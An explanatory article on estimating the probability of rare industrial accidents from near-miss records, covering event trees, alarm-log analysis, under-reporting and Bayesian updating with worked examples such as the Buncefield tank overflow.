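# Using near-misses to update accident probabilities, in process plants and in AI

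## How near-misses can inform estimates of rare accidents

Dynamic risk assessment estimates the probability of a serious accident at an industrial plant and updates that estimate as operating data arrive. Engineers developed it for refineries, chemical works and oil platforms, where explosions are rare but smaller problems are common, such as a stuck valve or high pressure that an operator or an automatic shutdown corrects. Analysts use data on these smaller problems and Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to estimate how often dangerous situations arise and how often the plant's defences fail. They then use these estimates to calculate the chance of an accident that the plant may never have had. Artificial intelligence poses a similar statistical problem, since no AI system has yet caused deaths on a mass scale while reports of smaller failures accumulate.

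### Why counting accidents does not work

The obvious way to estimate how often something happens is to divide the number of events by the exposure, meaning the operating time or number of uses observed. Three pump failures in six years give an estimate of 0.5 failures a year. This method works well only when events are plentiful. *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, a study of British train derailments by Quigley, Bedford and Walls, gives the example of an event with a true rate of one in 20 years. The probability that it does not happen in ten years is 0.6, and the estimate is then zero. If it happens in the eleventh year, the estimate jumps to 0.091 a year, nearly double the true rate, although the hazard has not changed. Of the 59 kinds of passenger derailment in the study's data, 54% had not occurred in six years, so the method would put their rates at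 zero even though they were possible.

Major plant accidents are much rarer than one in 20 years. *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the catastrophic failure rate of a large storage tank at five in a million per year. A depot that runs 20 such tanks for 30 years accumulates 600 tank-years and should expect 0.003 failures. Even if its tanks were ten times as likely to fail, it would have a 97% chance of a clean record, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a depot is as safe as its neighbours. At the usual 95% confidence, 600 tank-years without a failure rule out only rates above about one in 200 tank-years, a thousand times the HSE figure.

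### Generic data, fixed at the design stage

Plants still need to estimate the risk of rare accidents, and they can do so with quantitative risk assessment. Kalantarnia (2009) describes the method in *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory*. Engineers identify what could go wrong and how, estimate its probability and consequences, and multiply the two to get the risk. If the risk exceeds a set limit, they change the design and calculate again. The nuclear industry pioneered the technique, and the chemical industry adopted it from the late 1970s, after disasters such as the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, as Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013) recount in *Improve Process Safety with Near-Miss Analysis*.

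The probabilities come largely from generic tables like the HSE's. A generic rate is based on a count pooled over many sites. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* names its two essential parts as the accidents and the population of plant in which they happened. Pooling gets rid of the zero count, but the resulting rate describes an average installation, often an old one. HSE inspectors derived many of their rates in the early 1980s while assessing chlorine plants, and the agency offers them to other users only as a starting point where site data are missing. Published values also differ greatly. A 1991 report in the HSE's bibliography gives rates for the catastrophic failure of liquid storage tanks that range from about one in a hundred to one in ten million per tank per year. Oktem and colleagues cite a European study of an ammonia store which found that estimates from generic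 databases could vary widely with the choice of source.

The estimates then stay fixed. Kalantarnia's main criticism of the conventional method is that it cannot revise the risk during the life of the plant, as equipment ages, people intervene and upsets accumulate. Khakzad Rostami (2012), in *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, makes the same objection to the diagrams on which the calculations are based. A company can repeat the whole assessment every few years, but the conventional calculation does not use near-misses, so a plant that has had forty since its last assessment may get the same risk estimate as one that has had none.

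### A tank that overfills

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, the official account by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes two forms of level control: a gauge that employees used to monitor the filling, and an independent high-level switch meant to stop it automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, and the explosion and fires caused more than $1.6 billion of damage. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service that August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). An analysis from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, adds that staff had started timing the filling with alarm clocks.

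A slightly simplified version of this case illustrates the field's basic terms. An *initiating event* is the first departure from normal operation that could lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. Here, the gauge sticks during a fill, so the level rises while the display stays the same. A *safety barrier* is equipment or a human action meant to stop the initiating event from becoming an accident. The tank's two barriers are the staff, with their alarm clocks, and the high-level switch. A *demand* is an occasion on which a barrier has to work. Every stuck gauge places a demand on the staff, but it places one on the switch only if the staff miss the rising level. The *end state* is how the sequence finishes. In this case, the staff stop the pump, the switch stops it, or petrol overflows from the tank.

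A *near-miss* is a sequence that began with an initiating event and stopped before serious harm. Buncefield had a near-miss each time the gauge stuck in the autumn of 2005 and the tank did not overflow. The term *accident precursor* is broader and covers any recorded event or condition that forms part of a path to an accident. If an inspector had found the dead switch when no initiating event had occurred, that would have been a precursor but not a near-miss.

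### From near-misses to an accident rate

An overflow requires the gauge to stick, the staff to miss it and the switch to fail. Its rate is therefore a product:

overflows per year = (stuck gauges per year) × (probability that the staff miss one) × (probability that the switch then fails)

Suppose a depot's gauge sticks four times a year, the staff miss 3% of these occasions, and the switch that should then stop the pump fails on 1% of demands. The expected rate is 0.0012 overflows a year, or one in about 800 years. No depot will operate long enough to confirm this figure by counting overflows, but in ten years this one should see about 40 stuck gauges and perhaps one demand on the switch. Each near-miss adds one to the count of initiating events and shows which barriers failed and which one held. If the switch stops the pump, for example, the depot can record a failure by the staff and a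 success for the switch.

Oktem and colleagues ran this calculation on a real refinery unit, a catalytic cracker, using its alarm records over 13 periods of equal length. One key variable left its normal range an average of 142 times per period. The operators' first corrective action failed 7.4% of the time, their second failed 85% of the time, and an automatic override controller failed 1.7% of the time. The emergency shutdown was the next safeguard after these. They estimated one accident in about 31 periods, although the unit had none during the study.

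The example also exposes a weakness of near-miss data, which are abundant for the first barrier but scarce for the last because each barrier that works keeps demands from reaching the next. The published failure rates imply only about 0.15 demands on the shutdown system per period, or two in the whole study. Oktem and colleagues acknowledge that the system's failure probability is "relatively uncertain" because there is so little data. Their accident figure implies a probability of roughly one in five, which would be alarming for a shutdown system and probably reflects their starting assumptions more than the hardware. With a probability of one in fifty instead, the accident estimate would fall to about one in 330 periods.

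The accuracy of the product also depends on how well each probability fits the situation in which it is applied. A switch may fail once in a hundred routine tests but much more often when other equipment has already failed. The JRC found that the tank's level alarms at Buncefield took their signal from the gauge, so when the gauge stuck, the alarms were useless too. Treating the gauge and alarms as separate protections and multiplying their failure probabilities would have underestimated the chance that both would fail.

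### Bayes' theorem

Counting alone would still give poor estimates for a barrier that has faced two demands. Bayes' theorem lets the analyst combine a few observations with what was already known. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D:

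P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before the new data, and P(H | D) is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*. P(D) is the overall probability of the data across all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

The manager of the invented depot is unsure whether the night crew is alert or overstretched. An alert crew misses one stuck gauge in a hundred, while an overstretched crew misses one in five. There is a 10% chance that the crew is overstretched, so the overall probability of a miss is 2.9%, rounded to 3% above. One night the gauge sticks, the crew does not notice, and the switch stops the pump.

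| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a miss | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert crew | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.31 |
| Overstretched crew | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.69 |

The two products sum to 0.029, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The manager should now think the crew is more likely overstretched than not, and put the probability that it misses the next stuck gauge at 14%. With the other two factors held fixed, the estimated overflow rate rises from one in about 860 years to one in about 180. A full update would also count one more stuck gauge and one more success for the switch. If the crew had caught the stuck gauge, the probability that it was overstretched would have fallen only from 10% to about 8%, since even an overstretched crew catches most stuck gauges.

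Real applications replace the two hypotheses with a continuous range of possible failure probabilities, but the logic is the same. Kalantarnia takes the prior from design-stage data and expert judgement, so the updating still starts from the generic figures of the conventional assessment. A bad prior can distort the result. A manager who gave the hypothesis of an overstretched crew a prior of exactly zero would still believe the crew was alert after any number of near-misses.

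### Where the method came from

Nuclear engineers were the first to analyse precursors systematically. In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of American commercial reactors, urged regulators to apply the same kind of analysis to each precursor when it occurred. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and published the programme's first major report in 1982 (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004).

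Statistical methods for analyzing precursors matured in the 1990s. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident frequencies from precursors. Their *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (1995) challenged the assumption, common in earlier Bayesian work, that successive barrier failures are independent. They thought this assumption was a substantive problem because evidence about such dependencies is among the most valuable information that precursors provide. Yi and Bier (1998), in *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, used copulas, which are functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one, to build priors in which a system's failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions differ but are correlated.

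Chemical engineers adopted this approach later. *Overview on Dynamic Approaches to Risk Management in Process Facilities* (Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani, 2015) credits Meel and Seider (2006) with the first thorough method of this kind for process plants, called "dynamic failure assessment". It updated the failure probabilities of a plant's safety systems using the plant's own incidents and near-misses. *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* (Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt, 2009) built on this method and tested the result on a storage tank of hazardous chemicals, where the updated failure frequencies differed significantly from the conventional ones over the life of the unit. Kalantarnia's thesis of the same year added the costs of each possible outcome to estimate risk in dollars as it changed over time.

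In 2011, Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte began doing the calculation with bow-ties, diagrams that link an accident's causes to its consequences, and with Bayesian networks, graphs in which evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. Unlike the standard diagrams, their networks could represent barriers that fail together. *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Furnace System Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Chati, Zerrouki and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by combining a bow-tie with a network that changes over time.

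## Building the event tree and counting near-misses from plant records

Plants keep alarm logs, shutdown records and written reports, but not the rates and failure probabilities that go into an accident estimate. An analyst has to turn these records into counts before applying Bayes' theorem. Analysts usually do this with an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from one initiating event and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails.

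### A tree for one tank

The analyst begins by choosing a unit and an initiating event. Plants commonly have a list of candidates from a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the equipment and asks what could leak, react or break. During this study, the team often also decides which measurements should trigger an automatic shutdown when they stray too far (Moskowitz, 2016, *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation*). Suppose the unit is a storage tank and the initiating event is a high-level excursion, in which the liquid rises above its normal maximum. A leak at the base of the same tank would need its own tree, because the barriers against overfilling would not stop it.

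Next come the barriers, in the order in which they act. This tank has three. A high-level alarm sounds and the operator stops the inflow. If the level keeps rising, an automatic shut-off closes the inlet valve. If the valve stays open, a relief system carries the excess liquid away to a safe place. That makes four end states, one for each barrier that could stop the sequence and one for the case in which none does. Every excursion must fit exactly one of them. The tank had ten excursions in two years:

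| Path through the tree | End state | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the inflow | Normal operation continues | 7 |
| Operator fails, shut-off works | Filling stops automatically | 2 |
| Operator and shut-off fail, relief system works | Excess liquid drains safely | 1 |
| All three fail | Major release | 0 |

The end states are enough to work out the demands and failures. An excursion reaches a barrier only if every earlier barrier has failed. The demands on a barrier are therefore the events that it stopped plus the events that went further, and its failures are the events that went further. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of events that each barrier stopped, and n₄ is the number of accidents, then for barrier k:

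demands = nₖ + nₖ₊₁ + … + n₄

failures = nₖ₊₁ + … + n₄

| Barrier | Demands | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | 10 | 3 |
| Automatic shut-off | 3 | 1 |
| Relief system | 1 | 0 |

These counts and the two years of exposure are all that the update will need from the tank's records.

The counts can mislead if a barrier had no chance to act. In Moskowitz's tree, an operator responds to a first alarm and then more forcefully to a second, and an automatic interlock shuts the plant down if the variable stays in the danger zone for a set time, typically seconds. If the designers leave out that delay, the second response can never succeed, and the tree will show it failing every time, however good the operator is. A safe end state can also hide a barrier that doesn't work. At Buncefield, counting demands would not have revealed that the switch was inoperative as long as the staff kept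 stopping the pump in time.

### Reading near-misses from the alarm log

An analyst could fill in the tank's tree by hand, but not a refinery's. A typical plant monitors several hundred variables and generates 30 to 50 million data points a day, according to *Dynamic Risk Analysis and Real-Time Leading Indicators*. Pariyani, Seider, Oktem and Soroush developed a way to fill in event trees from the alarms that these variables set off. Their premise, set out in *Incidents Investigation and Dynamic Analysis of Large Alarm Databases in Chemical Plants* (2010), is that a variable has produced a near-miss when it leaves its normal range and returns.

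The plant's control system already logs most of the data the method needs. *Dynamic Risk Analysis* (2009), a conference paper on a refinery that processes more than 250,000 barrels of oil a day, describes a log containing a tag for each variable, each alarm's type and priority, and the times when the variable crossed the alarm limit in either direction. A separate database records emergency shutdowns.

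Oktem and colleagues describe how alarm limits divide the range of each variable into coloured bands. Green is normal, yellow lies beyond the first alarm limit, and orange lies beyond the second. In the red band, the plant's last defences take over, up to an emergency shutdown. An abnormal event is "least-critical" if the variable gets no further than yellow, "moderately critical" if it reaches orange, and "most critical" if it reaches red. The grade shows which barriers failed. The operators' first response worked if the variable turned back in the yellow band, but if it reached orange, that response failed and the second was needed.

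Their full tree has seven paths and six barriers: the basic control system, two levels of operator response, an override controller that takes drastic automatic action, an automatic shutdown and a manual shutdown. The control system's successes are not recorded, because a variable that stays in the green band sets off no alarm. Oktem and colleagues therefore measure that system's performance by the number of excursions per week, and estimate failure probabilities only for the barriers after it.

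Each excursion adds one path to the record, and the paths pile up quickly: about a million over several months of operation, according to Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*. They condense the paths with multisets. A multiset is a collection in which the same item can appear more than once and the order does not matter. If O stands for an excursion that the operator stopped, S for one that the shut-off stopped and R for one that reached the relief system, the tank's two years become

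{O, O, O, O, O, O, O, S, S, R} = {O × 7, S × 2, R × 1}

Three totals replace the ten records, and a million records would also reduce to three totals. These totals are all the analyst needs to count demands and failures, and using them makes the Bayesian step fast enough to run in real time. However, they don't preserve the order or timing of events. Three operator failures in one week give the same totals as three spread over two years, so it makes sense to keep separate totals for each short period.

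### Results from a refinery and a hydrogen plant

The refinery study covered the catalytic cracker discussed earlier, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. It logged as many as 5,000 to 10,000 alarms a day, and the analysts updated their estimates every week for 13 weeks. Multiplying out the averages that Oktem and colleagues published for its key variable gives approximate counts for the whole study:

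| Barrier | Demands | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| First operator response | 1,850 | 137 |
| Second operator response | 137 | 116 |
| Override controller | 116 | 2 |
| Emergency shutdown | 2 | 0 |

Because the second operator response failed so often, Oktem and colleagues advise the refinery to concentrate on keeping the variable out of the orange band. In their 2010 analysis, Pariyani and colleagues also measured how long variables took to recover. The recovery times helped to identify the variables that gave operators trouble, and led to suggested changes in the alarm system. A plant could use findings like these even without calculating an accident probability.

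The group then applied the method to a hydrogen plant run by the gas company Air Liquide. In *Risk Analysis using Large Alarm Databases*, Fan, Seider and colleagues started with 2.7 million alarm records from three years. Their programs searched a table of 1,152,980 alarm entries and found 75,649 abnormal events: 70,240 least critical, 296 moderately critical and 5,113 most critical. An analyst who counted each entry as a near-miss would have overstated the number of near-misses about fifteenfold.

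The totals resemble the refinery's. About 7% of the excursions went beyond the first band, and 95% of those went all the way to the last. Poor second responses at both plants could explain this, but so could the alarm settings. Oktem and Pariyani founded Near-Miss Management to sell this kind of analysis. The company's patent, *Dynamic prediction of risk levels for manufacturing operations through leading risk indicators*, notes that some variables have only one alarm and that the shutdown limit sometimes coincides with the second alarm. When the two limits coincide, the operator has no room to act between them, and the tree records a failure that nobody could have prevented. Fan and colleagues' totals combine many variables, so they cannot show how often this happened.

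Some of the least-critical events are small excursions that would fade without any help. They are not true initiating events, and counting them makes the first barrier look better than it is. If three of the tank's seven operator successes were excursions that would have settled anyway, the operator's true record is 3 failures in 7 demands, not 3 in 10. Other events may threaten the product more than the plant. *Improving Process Safety and Product Quality using Large Databases*, by Pariyani, Seider and colleagues, deliberately includes quality variables alongside safety ones, which provides more data but makes the link to an accident less direct. An analyst can reduce these problems by choosing the variables more narrowly. For a styrene process, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk assessment of chemical process considering dynamic probability of near misses*, tracked the flow rates,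 levels, pressures and temperatures that they associated with the risk of process failure.

### Alarm logs and written reports

Written reports are the other main source of near-miss data. Many companies run formal programmes to collect them. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) divides the work of such a programme into seven stages, based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities. A report exists only if somebody notices the event, thinks it worth reporting and finds the time to write it up. An alarm log does not depend on any of this, so it captures the routine successes that people rarely write down.

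The log covers only what the sensors measure, however. At Buncefield, the alarms depended on the faulty gauge, so an alarm log would have shown no excursion on the nights when the gauge stuck. The staff's use of alarm clocks was better evidence of the problem than anything in the control system. People can also switch alarms off. The inventors on Near-Miss Management's patent visited an offshore facility in 2011 where the operators had silenced most of the low-priority alarms. If a variable has no alarm or a silenced one, an analyst can sometimes find the excursions by checking the stored sensor readings against a limit.

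Written reports can describe leaks, mistakes and causes that no sensor picks up, but they too have serious gaps. In March 2005, a fatal explosion occurred at BP's Texas City refinery during the start-up of a distillation column. *Don’t Miss Important Warning Signs*, an editorial in the chemical engineering magazine CEP, reports that in the previous five years the drum involved in the accident had released smaller amounts of material from its vent 19 times. In two start-ups during that period, the pressure in the column came close to the level at which the relief valve opens, and in two more it reached that level and probably opened the valve. An event tree would count the last two as probable demands on a late barrier. But investigators found that the refinery had failed to report, fully investigate or follow up some of the earlier incidents. The Baker Panel, which examined BP's American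 refineries after the explosion, concluded that the company's safety management system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near-misses, according to *Near Miss Reporting Behavior and the Safety Climate* (2011).

### What missing events do to the counts

The effect of under-reporting depends on which events go missing. In the simplest case, every event has the same chance q of being recorded, whatever its end state. The recorded rate is then q times the true rate. If q is one half, the tank's ten recorded excursions mean there were about twenty, and the true rate is ten a year instead of five. The proportion of failures at each barrier stays the same on average, since successes and failures are equally likely to be missed. The estimated accident rate is therefore too low by the same factor q.

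In practice, people are more likely to leave out an early success than a failure. Suppose that the tank's ten events came from written reports, and that the operators had not bothered to report seven further excursions that they stopped at the first alarm. The operator barrier then failed 3 times in 17 demands, or 18%, but the record shows 3 in 10, or 30%. More generally, if the record includes a share s of a barrier's successes and a share f of its failures, then

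recorded odds of failure = true odds of failure × f / s

Here f is 1 and s is one half, so the odds double from 3 to 14 to 3 to 7.

This error need not affect the accident rate. The incomplete record gives 5 excursions a year and a 30% failure rate, which makes 1.5 operator failures a year. The complete record gives 8.5 excursions a year and a failure rate of 3 in 17, which also makes 1.5. Leaving out successes lowers the excursion rate and raises the failure rate, and the two errors cancel. They no longer cancel if the analyst takes the two rates from different sources. Combining 8.5 excursions a year from an alarm log with the 30% from written reports gives 2.55 operator failures a year, which is 70% too high. Using a prior for either rate can also prevent the errors from cancelling.

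Missing a report of an event that got far along the tree can distort the estimates much more. If nobody had reported the excursion that reached the relief system, the records would show no shut-off failures in two demands, instead of one in three, and no demands on the relief system.

### Measuring under-reporting and correcting for it

Some of the best evidence on missing successes comes from a Dutch chemical plant with an unusually good reporting culture. Its 200 employees and its contractors submitted about two reports a day under a guarantee that they would not be punished. But van der Schaaf and Kanse looked at 50 of these reports for *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* and found very few about mistakes that operators had made and then corrected themselves. They asked the 24 operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days, and 21 took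 part. The diaries described 33 such recoveries, and the operators said they would have reported only three of them.

The operators explained not reporting the events by writing that there were no lessons to learn, that the system was not meant for such events, or that they had put everything right themselves. None mentioned being afraid or ashamed, so fear does not seem to have been the cause. They judged the potential consequences to be as serious, on average, as those of the incidents they normally reported. However, 20 of the 50 events from the reporting system had led to minor repair costs, compared with one of the 33 in the diaries. The plant's reports therefore favoured events in which the recovery was late or incomplete, a bias that makes an early barrier look worse than it is.

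The diaries averaged 2.2 recoveries per shift. If the other crews were similar, a plant working three shifts a day would have had six or seven recoveries a day, compared with about two reports a day of all kinds. The study was small, covered one type of event, and relied on what operators said they would have reported. Other plants should therefore not apply its 9% reporting rate directly, but any plant could repeat the exercise at little cost.

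A survey is cheaper still, but its results need careful interpretation. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* found that, among 1,551 operating-room nurses in China who had seen a near-miss in the past year, 30.8% had formally reported at least one. But q is the share of near-misses reported, not the share of nurses who reported one, and most of the nurses had seen several. Taking the middle of each range in the published counts gives roughly 1,260 reports for at least 6,500 sightings, so q was closer to 20%, or somewhat different if several nurses saw the same event.

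An analyst who has both an alarm log and written reports can estimate q directly by checking how many of the logged excursions have a matching report. This is best done separately for each end state, since q probably differs between the operator's successes and the relief system's demands. Two incomplete records can also be used to estimate the total number of excursions, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that a plant's written reports cover 10 excursions, its shift log covers 12, and 8 appear in both. The reports include two-thirds of the excursions in the shift log, so they probably include about two-thirds of all excursions, which puts the total at 15. This assumes that events in one record are no more likely than the rest to appear in the second. Memorable events tend to appear in both, which would make 15 an underestimate.

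An analyst who has an estimate of q can correct the rate by multiplying the exposure by q. Two years of records at a q of one half count as one year of complete records. If q is uncertain, it needs its own probability distribution, and the resulting range for the true rate can be wide. For the tank's five recorded excursions a year, a q between 0.3 and 0.8 gives a true rate of about 6 to 17 a year. More reports of the same kind will not narrow this range, because the recorded count depends only on the product of q and the true rate. The share of excursions reported can also change over time. If a safety campaign persuades operators to report 60% of excursions instead of 30%, the recorded rate will double even though the tank is as safe as before, and an analyst who assumes a constant q will conclude that the plant has become more dangerous.

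## Updating event rates and barrier failure probabilities

The tank's relief system worked on its only demand in two years, so dividing failures by demands would make both its failure probability and the accident rate zero. Bayesian updating avoids this by combining each count with a prior. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) took distributions for component failure rates from the literature and revised them with a plant's own data.

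Kalantarnia builds on Meel and Seider's dynamic failure assessment, which does the same with near-misses, and divides the procedure into five steps:

1. Identify the accident scenario, its initiating event and its barriers, and draw the event tree.
2. Choose a prior distribution for each failure probability, using design-stage data and expert judgement.
3. Record the plant's incidents and near-misses every year, and form the likelihood from the cumulative counts.
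4. Combine the two by Bayes' theorem, and recalculate the probability of each end state.
5. Estimate the cost of each end state in dollars, and multiply it by the probability to get the risk.

The tank's tree completes the first step. The next three steps need one kind of prior for the event rate, which can be any positive number, and another for the barrier failure probabilities, which must lie between zero and one.

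### The rate of initiating events

If excursions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the number n that occur in T years follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n | λ) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

The analyst does not know λ, so it gets a prior. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Multiplying this density by the part of the Poisson formula that depends on λ gives

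λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λⁿ e^(−λT) = λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior has the same form. Here it reduces the update to two additions:

posterior mean rate = (a + n) / (b + T)

In this formula, the prior has the same effect as *a* events already seen in *b* years, so *b* is the prior's weight in years. The tank's prior is Gamma(2, 1), equivalent to two excursions in one year. After ten more excursions in two years, the posterior is Gamma(12, 3), with a mean of 4 a year. This is closer to the observed rate of 5 than to the prior mean of 2 because the data cover two years and the prior counts as only one.

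Some software expects 1/b as the second parameter. Entering b instead makes no difference for Gamma(2, 1), but it changes the mean of Gamma(12, 3) from 4 excursions a year to 36.

Analysts should check the assumption of a constant rate. If nine of the tank's ten excursions occurred in one of the two years, they should doubt it, because a constant rate produces a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. A faulty pump might have caused a cluster of excursions in one month, and treating those excursions as independent would make the posterior too narrow.

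Kalantarnia applies the cumulative counts to the original prior. An analyst can instead use last year's posterior as this year's prior and add only the new counts, which gives the same result. Adding the cumulative counts to last year's posterior would count the old events twice.

With either method, an excursion from ten years ago counts as much as one from last week. Suppose the tank had 40 excursions in its first ten years, which gives a posterior mean of 3.8 a year. If the true rate then doubled and there were eight excursions the next year, the estimate would rise only to 4.2. An analyst who expects the plant to change can discard old data or give them less weight, but the estimate will then be less precise.

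### The failure probability of each barrier

For a barrier, the data are the numbers of failures and successes. If the barrier fails with the same probability p on every demand, independently of the other demands, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Its dependence on p is

p^(failures) × (1 − p)^(successes)

The conjugate prior is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with density proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) and mean α/(α + β). Moskowitz chooses it because it is confined to values between 0 and 1 and because a mean and a variance are enough to determine its two parameters. The posterior is Beta(α + failures, β + successes), so

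posterior mean probability = (α + failures) / (α + β + demands)

The prior therefore carries the weight of α + β demands, with α failures and β successes. The Beta(1, 9) prior for the tank's operators is equivalent to one failure in ten demands.

Demands are easy to confuse with successes in this update, and Kalantarnia does so in a worked example about a nuclear reactor that has lost its outside power supply. The event of interest is that a certain relief valve is not called on. The prior is Beta(10.56, 0.44), with a mean of 0.96. According to the thesis's table, there were two occasions and the event happened on one of them. The update should therefore add one to each parameter, which gives a mean of 11.56/13, or 0.89. Kalantarnia adds one to the first and two to the second and gets 0.83, as if there had been three occasions. Confusing demands with successes makes no difference until a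 barrier's first failure, because the two counts are equal until then, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

### Choosing the prior and its weight

To set a prior, the analyst chooses a best estimate and decides how much evidence it should count as. For an event rate, these are the mean m and the weight b, and a = m × b. For a barrier's failure probability, α is the mean times the weight, and β is the weight minus α.

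The weight matters as much as the mean. Three priors for the operators could all have a mean of 10% and still lead to different conclusions from three failures in ten demands:

| Prior | Weight in demands | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 28% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 20% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 100 | 12% |

An engineer may find it easier to give a range than a weight. For a prior of the form Beta(1, β), the probability that p exceeds a value x is (1 − x)^β. If an engineer is 95% sure that the relief system fails on fewer than 3% of demands, then (0.97)^β = 0.05, so β is about 98. The tank's Beta(1, 99) is therefore a reasonable prior for that engineer.

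If the information comes as a mean m and a variance v, the weight follows from

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

A mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.09 give a prior weight of about 10, or roughly Beta(1, 9). Generic databases can supply the mean, but counting all their pooled experience as prior weight would keep the plant's own data from having much effect. The spread between sites is a better basis for the weight, and an analyst can estimate that spread from the records of several plants.

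Moskowitz uses simulation to set the beta prior for a barrier's failure probability. The test case is a steam-methane reformer, a furnace in which natural gas and steam react to make hydrogen. A program draws a size for an upset, such as a fall in steam pressure, and simulates the plant many times with different operator response times. It records the share of runs in which the barrier fails to prevent a shutdown, then repeats this for other sizes of upset. The mean and variance of these shares determine the prior, which is therefore informed even for a barrier that has seldom acted.

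Moskowitz notes that running more simulations makes the prior narrower, but extra runs reduce only the simulation's random error. A precise answer from a model that misrepresents the plant deserves little weight. Moskowitz therefore assesses the models against plant data, using four versions of the process model and five versions of the model of operators' response times. An analyst without such a comparison can keep the simulated mean and give the prior less weight.

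### The tank after two years

The tank's four priors have means of 2 excursions a year, 10%, 5% and 1%. Their product is 0.0001, or one accident in 10,000 years. The records change them as follows:

| Quantity | Prior | Data | Posterior | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excursions per year | Gamma(2, 1) | 10 in 2 years | Gamma(12, 3) | 2 | 4 |
| Operator failure | Beta(1, 9) | 3 in 10 | Beta(4, 16) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
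| Shut-off failure | Beta(1, 19) | 1 in 3 | Beta(2, 21) | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| Relief-system failure | Beta(1, 99) | 0 in 1 | Beta(1, 100) | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Multiplying the posterior means gives the new accident rate:

4 × 0.20 × 0.087 × 0.0099 = 0.00069 a year

That is about 6.9 accidents in 10,000 years, or one in 1,450 years. The estimate is nearly seven times the original, although the tank has had no accident. The event rate and the operator failure probability each contribute a factor of 2, and the shut-off contributes a factor of 1.7.

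The prior for the relief system is equivalent to 100 demands, so one success lowers the estimated failure probability only from 1% to 0.99%. The estimate still comes almost entirely from the prior. Halving it would take about 100 successful demands, and because excursions reach the relief system an estimated once in 14 years, that would take over 1,400 years.

The final estimate therefore depends on an assumption about which the near-misses provide little evidence. With the same records, an analyst who began with Beta(1, 19) for the relief system would get a posterior mean of 4.8% and an accident rate of 33 in 10,000 years. The update gives better evidence about how much the risk has changed than about its absolute level, because both priors lead to an increase of between six and seven times.

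For the fifth step, Kalantarnia uses a severity scale that runs from less than $10,000 in damage to more than $10 million, with equivalent classes for injuries, environmental harm and loss of reputation. If a major release from the tank would cost $20 million, the expected annual loss from such releases rises from $2,000 to about $14,000. The same calculation covers the milder end states. If each automatic stop costs $10,000 in lost work, the expected annual cost of stops rises from $1,900 to $7,300. A single total can hide the difference between frequent nuisances and a possible disaster, so it makes sense to report the end states separately as well.

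### Predicting next year's events

The update can also predict how many excursions the tank will have next year. Kalantarnia takes this step from the work of Meel and colleagues. If λ were known, next year's count y would follow a Poisson distribution. Since it is not, the calculation averages the Poisson probabilities over the posterior for λ:

P(y | data) = ∫ P(y | λ) × P(λ | data) dλ

For a gamma posterior, the result is a negative binomial distribution. With A = a + n and B = b + T, it is

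P(y | data) = [Γ(A + y) / (Γ(A) y!)] × [B/(B + 1)]^A × [1/(B + 1)]^y

Γ is the gamma function, which equals (A − 1)! when A is a whole number. For the tank, A = 12 and B = 3, so the probability of no excursions next year is (3/4)¹², or 3%. The next table compares the prediction with one that treats the rate as exactly 4 a year.

| Excursions next year | Negative binomial | Poisson with a rate of 4 |
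|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% |
| 1 to 3 | 43% | 42% |
| 4 to 6 | 40% | 46% |
| 7 to 9 | 12% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Both distributions have a mean of 4, but the negative binomial gives more probability to extreme counts because the rate may be higher or lower than 4. Ten or more excursions would be unusual enough to suggest that something at the tank had changed.

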